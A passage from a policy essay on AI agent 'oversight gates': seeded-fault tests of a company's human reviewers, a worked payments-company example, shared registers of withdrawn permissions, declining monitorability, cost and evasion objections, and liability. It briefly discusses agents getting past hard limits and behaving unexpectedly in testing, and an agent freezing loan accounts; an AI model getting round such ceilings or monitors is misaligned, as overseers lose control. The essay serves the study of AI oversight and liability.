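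An appeal also has to cover how the test was run. In December 2025, a federal court hearing a Maryland surgeon's challenge to a data bank report found that the data bank did not have to consider whether the hospital had followed its own bylaws, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Physician Quality Clearinghouse Beats Adverse Report Claims* (2025). An appeal that only checked the score would be of little use to an organisation complaining that half of the planted faults were actually correct changes.

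### Whether developers should share a register

A company that loses a permission from one developer could immediately sign up with another. Developers could prevent this by sharing a register of withdrawn permissions, but they should not automatically refuse every company on it, because reviewers who miss one agent's mistakes might catch another's, whereas missing backups are a danger with any agent. Before granting the same permission, the next developer should have to find out what happened and test the company.

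Permanent entries could also be unfair. In *Doe v Rodgers Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2023), a doctor argued that data bank reports "broadly and permanently preclude future employment" without due process. That is one side's argument, and Duntsch found work after a report. Still, a small company could fail if every developer turned it away. Each entry should name the agent, the model, the permission and the reason. It should also include the company's reply and expire once the company passes a new test.

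The data bank's weaknesses suggest other rules. Developers should report every withdrawal, however short, because with a 30-day threshold they will issue 29-day suspensions to avoid reporting. They should also report any customer that leaves during an investigation, and pay a fine if they fail to report. They may need legal protection, because competitors who agree to refuse a customer could face antitrust claims. Congress protected hospital reviewers partly because it found that the threat of such claims discouraged peer review.

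A register would have no hold over companies that run models no developer can switch off.

### One failed test at the payments company

Suppose the payments company has improved its oversight and earned permission for its agent to change bank details without prior approval. Its reviewers check every change before the next payments go out. As in the earlier loss calculation, the agent makes 10,000 changes a month, 1 in 2,000 is harmful, each harmful change that gets through costs $20,000, and the company accepts losses of up to $20,000 a month. (All the figures are invented, and for simplicity the reviewers stop every fault they catch in time.)

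Every quarter, an assessor plants 20 faults, and the company fails if its reviewers miss five or more. This time they miss six.

A catch rate of 70% would mean losing about $30,000 a month. But that estimate comes from only 20 faults, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 49%, which would mean losing $51,000. On the first day, the gateway therefore cuts the agent's limit to 3,900 changes a month, which keeps the expected loss just under $20,000 even at the lower rate. The agent finishes its current change, and the rest of its work is queued. Staff make the urgent changes by hand. The agent keeps its separate permission to correct spelling.

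A failed test may be a false alarm, because reviewers who catch 90% of faults have about a 16% chance of failing at least one of four quarterly tests. So the company loses some volume rather than the whole permission, and the developer does not put it on a register.

**The first week.** Two new reviewers, who replaced experienced colleagues a month earlier, missed five of the six faults. The company appeals against the sixth, arguing that the planted change was correct. The assessor agrees, but five misses are still a failure. The company asks every customer whose bank details changed in the past month to confirm them through a phone number or email address already on file. One customer finds a wrong account number, and the company corrects it before the next payment.

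**Weeks two and three.** The new reviewers work alongside experienced ones and see which faults they missed.

In weeks four to seven, the assessor plants 50 new faults and allows at most five misses. Reviewers who catch 80% of faults would have about a 5% chance of passing, while those who catch 95% would have a 96% chance. The company mixes in copies of old changes to test the team at its full workload without letting the agent make more live changes. The reviewers miss three of the planted faults, so they pass.

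In week eight, a senior manager who doesn't benefit from the agent's savings signs a new permission, which names the current model and expires in three months. The gateway raises the limit to 7,000 changes a month for two weeks, and then to 10,000.

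## What are the strongest objections?

The payments company needed eight weeks to recover fully from one failed test. A critic who accepts that effort could still doubt that an oversight gate is worth having. The agent may soon be too capable for any reviewer to oversee, small organisations may not be able to afford the tests, and companies can switch to a model with no gate. A certificate may also reassure people too much or lead them to blame the wrong person.

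### Agents may outgrow their overseers

Overseers who have demonstrated competence may not remain competent as agents improve. A surgeon's proctor could also perform the operation, but an agent may soon do work that none of its reviewers could do or even follow. A company's staff could pass a test in January by finding errors planted in an agent's work, and by June be overseeing an agent whose mistakes they can't recognise.

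The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before their release, has evidence of a trend in this direction. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) defines an agent as monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it doing something undesirable. The paper, published in December 2026, reports that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

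Oversight is declining from a fairly good starting point. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises an earlier report based on 25 expert interviews. It concludes that existing techniques largely work for today's systems, but identifies more than twenty ways they could deteriorate. Some of this deterioration could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of the relevant properties.

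The experts disagreed about whether watching an agent's actions and blocking suspicious ones will be enough to prevent harm. An oversight gate depends heavily on the answer, because a seeded test measures how well reviewers catch and block such actions. If blocking them isn't enough, developers will need stronger evidence that the model itself is safe, which no test of a customer's reviewers can provide.

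Emergency measures have limits too. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an automatic shutdown works only if someone has foreseen the events that should trigger it, and that undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to. Restoring the payments company's database wouldn't recover money that has left the bank and disappeared.

#### Retesting and fixed limits

One reply is to retest the overseers at each model change, which is slow but manageable. The payments company's retest took four weeks. If the developer released a new model every three months, and the company kept the old one until its reviewers passed, the company would be using an outdated model about a third of the time.

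A more serious weakness of retesting is that testers can plant only faults they recognize as faults. Suppose a fifth of a future agent's harmful actions are too subtle for either the testers or the reviewers to recognize. Reviewers who catch 95% of the planted faults would then catch only 76% of the real ones, and their test score would stay at 95% even as the subtle share grew. The company could partly make up for this by checking results as well as actions. A reviewer may not understand why an agent rerouted a payment, but can still ask the customer whether the money arrived.

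The other reply is to set ceilings, meaning permissions that no test score can unlock. The payments company already has one, which bars its agent from ever deleting the database and its backups. A ceiling works even if nobody notices a problem, provided that the agent has no technical means of getting past it. That condition is hard to meet, because developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) points to recent incidents in which they did not, including one during the institute's own testing. Ceilings also make the company give up more useful work as agents improve.

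Together these replies are good enough when people can still judge the work, such as by checking whether an account number is correct, but they are much weaker for work people can't judge, such as redesigning the security of a large network. A good test score would mean very little there, and the ceiling would provide most of the protection.

### Small organisations may not afford the tests

Hospitals already face a version of this problem. In *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen welcome the Joint Commission's guidance on AI but think it will require substantial new spending on committees, audits and continuous monitoring. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and many are in rural areas with little money. A small hospital is more likely to buy a finished product and trust the seller's assurances. Among hospitals that used AI, only 61%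 had tested its accuracy locally and 44% had checked it for bias using their own data.

In the Harvard interview *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*, Cohen says that properly vetting one complex algorithm and how a hospital uses it can cost $300,000 to $500,000. This is a rough figure he heard from people at large hospital systems, and it covers vetting the AI rather than its overseers. He also worries that the hospitals AI might help most, those that lack specialists, are the least able to pay for the vetting.

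Small organisations would also have a statistical problem, because they need as many planted faults as large ones to prove the same catch rate. If a company plants no more than one fault in every 50 changes, so that faults stay rare, a test with 46 faults requires 2,300 changes. The payments company, with 10,000 changes a month, could finish in about a week. A small company with 200 a month would need nearly a year, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

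#### How one hospital relies on another

Medicare's telemedicine rules suggest a way to share the work. Suppose a 40-bed rural hospital has no neurologist, so it asks one at a city hospital to assess its stroke patients by video. The rural hospital would normally have to check her credentials and evaluate her work itself, although perhaps nobody there knows enough neurology to do it well.

The Code of Federal Regulations allows the rural hospital's board to have its medical staff rely on the city hospital's credentialing and privileging decisions when they recommend her privileges. The two hospitals must have a written agreement that ensures four things:

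- The city hospital participates in Medicare.
- The neurologist holds privileges there, and the city hospital provides a current list of them.
- She has a licence that the rural hospital's state issued or recognises.
- The rural hospital reviews her performance and sends the results to the city hospital. These must include every adverse event that results from her telemedicine work with its patients, and every complaint it has received about her.

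Without the reporting rule, the city hospital might never hear about a patient who got worse after the video call. A hospital can also rely on a telemedicine company that is not a hospital, if the company's process for checking doctors meets Medicare's standards and the other safeguards are in place.

#### Sharing an overseer

Small businesses could similarly hire a specialist firm to watch their agents. Fifty shops making 200 changes each a month would produce 10,000 in total, so the firm could complete a test as quickly as the payments company. If a full assessment cost $400,000, each shop would pay $8,000. The telemedicine safeguards would carry over fairly easily. The contract would say how fast the firm must respond, the firm would keep a current list of the models and permissions it had passed, and each shop would report every error the firm missed.

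However, the neurologist takes the same skills to both hospitals, whereas a shared reviewer knows less about each shop's customers than the shop's own staff do. Each shop should therefore plant a few faults of its own, and would still need working backups and someone with the authority to cut off the agent. The firm would also have to prove that it could cope if one faulty model update caused trouble at all fifty shops in the same morning.

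Relying on someone else's checks can also turn into neglect. Many of the files that Joint Commission inspectors found with no evaluation belonged to telemedicine doctors. Each hospital may have assumed that the other was checking.

Sharing also requires someone whom everyone trusts to set the standard. Palmieri and colleagues argue that it would be more rational to do much of the vetting once, as when hospitals rely on state agencies to license doctors. The Coalition for Health AI has proposed a network of private laboratories to do this for medical algorithms. The Biden administration favoured the approach, but the Trump administration opposes it. Critics fear that a coalition with so many industry members would entrench the dominant suppliers. Large companies might also shape the standards for overseers to keep out smaller competitors, much as some surgeons accuse rivals of misusing peer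 review.

Even so, a shared overseer would remove most of the extra cost for small organisations. The main remaining expense would be reliable backups, which any business with an agent in its live database should have anyway.

### What close oversight costs

A company uses an agent mainly to save work, so every hour its staff spend on oversight reduces the benefit. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, notes that a company could in theory avoid damage by checking all of an agent's output, but that doing so would make the agent much less useful. Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that oversight can undermine the main reason for having an agent.

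In the invented example of the payments company, making a month's changes by hand would take 833 hours. Having the agent make them would save more than half of that work, even if someone checked every change.

| Share of changes that reviewers check | Hours of checking a month | Share of manual work saved |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 333 | 60% |
| 60% | 200 | 76% |
| 10% | 33 | 96% |

If a reviewer's time costs $40 an hour, checking everything costs about $13,300 a month. With an agent that takes one harmful action in 2,000, reviewers who catch 90% of harmful actions in time prevent $90,000 in losses, far more than the checking costs. With an agent ten times as reliable, they prevent only $9,000, and the company would lose money on the reviewers. The economic objection therefore succeeds against a gate that requires the same close review of every agent, but not against one whose requirements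 depend on the agent's reliability and the possible damage.

This calculation also assumes that the company pays for the damage. If customers bear the cost of misdirected payments, the company has little financial reason to check even the less reliable agent. Herbosch describes the same problem when a doctor wrongly relies on an AI's reading of a scan, because the patient suffers most of the harm.

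### Companies can avoid the gate

A company that finds a gate too burdensome could choose a less strict supplier. It could also download an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own computers, and set up an agent without the developer's permission. AISI found that on cyber tasks, two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The results may differ for other kinds of work, but a company that avoids a gate might end up only about half a year behind the leading closed models.

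A gate could leave customers worse off by driving those who fail its test to models with no monitor. Suppose a company with weak reviewers has a monitor that stops 89% of harmful actions, so it loses $11,000 a month. It fails the test and moves to an equally reliable open model with no monitor, where it loses $100,000 a month. The extra $89,000 is slightly more than the $88,000 a gate would save if it prevented all losses at eight similar companies that stayed. Developers should therefore let customers who fail the test keep the monitor, and leave them enough autonomy to make staying worthwhile.

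How easily companies can avoid a gate depends on who enforces it.

| Enforcer | What it can do | Where its power ends |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Lock the setting that removes approvals, or close the account | A customer can leave or download another model |
| Insurer | Refuse cover or charge more, whichever model the company uses | Some companies have no insurance, and the insurer may discover a lapse only after a claim |
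| Customer | Require a valid certificate in the contract, and leave if it lapses | A large bank can insist on this, but an individual usually can't |
| Law | Require a certificate from every company in the country, and fine those without one | Officials have to find the agent, and may not be able to reach a company abroad |

Laws have the broadest reach, but they can still miss companies if they focus on the model or its developer. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that EU authorities can in some circumstances ask other firms to block online access to an AI system. Blocking access does not stop a copy already running on a company's own machines. The EU also places lighter duties on many open-source systems, and recent laws in California and New York apply to large developers.

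Regulating the permission would be more effective. A law could forbid payments companies from letting any agent change bank details without approval unless they have passed the test, whichever model the agent uses. Hospital privileges work similarly, since a surgeon at Deaconess can't avoid the proctored cases by using another manufacturer's robot.

Such a rule would probably work for an established payments company, because it depends on its bank, insurer and larger customers. It would work less well for a small online shop that nobody inspects. It would not stop criminals, but a test of competence isn't meant to do that.

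### A certificate may create false confidence

Customers can suffer more harm even after a company's reviewers improve, if the company then gives the agent much more work. A company with a certified catch rate of 90% still misses one harmful action in ten, but its managers may hear only that it passed. Suppose an agent takes two harmful actions a month and reviewers catch half of them, so one gets through. If the company trains its reviewers to catch 90% but then gives the agent six times as much work, the agent will take twelve harmful actions a month and 1.2 will get through.

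The volume limit on the certificate would prevent this, especially if the certificate also said how many errors the reviewers will probably miss at that volume. Customers may not read it carefully, but the company's insurer and larger clients probably would.

### Who should pay when an overseer misses a mistake

A certificate could also make it easy to blame the overseer for the agent's faults. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that froze customers' loan accounts with the approval of a reviewer who had 300 proposals to check each day. It calls such a reviewer a "moral crumple zone", the scholar Elish's term for a person who is blamed for a system's failure but lacked the authority or information to prevent it. The book argues that the company remains accountable, but adds that no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an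 agent and the person who reviews the agent's work.

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied how overseers see their own responsibility when a support system leaves them only one or a few choices. They recommend designing oversight so that people know enough, and have enough influence over events, to be genuinely responsible. The payments company's lone engineer has neither enough knowledge nor enough influence.

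#### Where jurors put the blame

Ordinary people often blame the AI itself, which can't pay compensation. In an experiment reported in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors, each judging two of four invented cases, such as one in which an AI system deleted business data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company providing the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

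About 36% of the participants blamed the AI in at least one case, and much of that blame later moved to the user or the victim. One participant first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the provider, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When the AI was excluded, the same person assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the provider and 45% to the user. The provider's share fell even though the AI's 15% had to be reassigned.

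Nguyen and colleagues counted such shifts in two ways. In 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI, the provider did not take on all of the AI's share. In 27%, the user or the victim took on more than a proportional share. The jurors judged written cases without discussing them, and none of the cases tested a professional reviewer. Still, the results suggest people would readily blame an overseer for an agent's fault.

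#### Dividing the liability

Herbosch argues that victims who did not choose to deal with an AI agent should be able to claim against both the developer and the deploying organisation. The organisation's share of liability should grow as it learns more about the agent and its limits, which gives developers a reason to explain them. The organisation should not be automatically liable for all harm, but it should not be able to make the developer pay for the organisation's carelessness. *Operational Agency* (2026) similarly judges a user's fault by what was known or knowable about the AI, and would treat developers as knowing about any danger that their system's records had flagged.

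Scholars do not agree on a single liability rule for AI. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, think different uses need different rules, including negligence, product liability and strict liability, which applies even to a careful defendant. Laws already differ by place. Nguyen and colleagues note that Colorado's 2026 law divides fault between developers and deploying organisations in certain discrimination cases, while the EU will apply strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026.

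According to an article in Lawfare, US courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, so failing an oversight gate's test could be used against a company in court. If Herbosch's approach became law, passing might also count against the company, by showing that it understood the agent well. Some companies would then prefer not to take the test, so the law would have to treat skipping it at least as severely as failing it.

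A fair division would follow what each party controls:

- The developer pays for faults in the agent or its monitor, and for dangers it knew about and did not disclose.
- The deploying organisation pays if it skips reviews or exceeds the certified volume. It also pays for the errors that the certificate predicted, because it accepted them in return for the savings.
- The assessor pays if it tested the organisation carelessly.
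- A reviewer does not personally pay for an honest mistake.

Several of these failures may contribute to the same loss, and the parties may then need a court to divide it.

The certificate would help the reviewer here, because if a team catches 90% of faults under test conditions, one missed account number is weak evidence of carelessness. The certificate would also make the remaining losses more predictable. With five harmful actions a month, the payments company should expect to miss about one every two months, and could set aside $10,000 a month or buy insurance.

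The customer also needs protection if one of the parties can't pay. Suppose a customer loses $100,000, and a court finds the payments company 70% at fault and the developer 30%. If the company is bankrupt and each party owes only its own share, the customer receives $30,000. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for those who provide or use AI without reasonable care. If the developer had been careless, the customer could then collect the full $100,000 from it, and the developer would have to try to recover the company's share.
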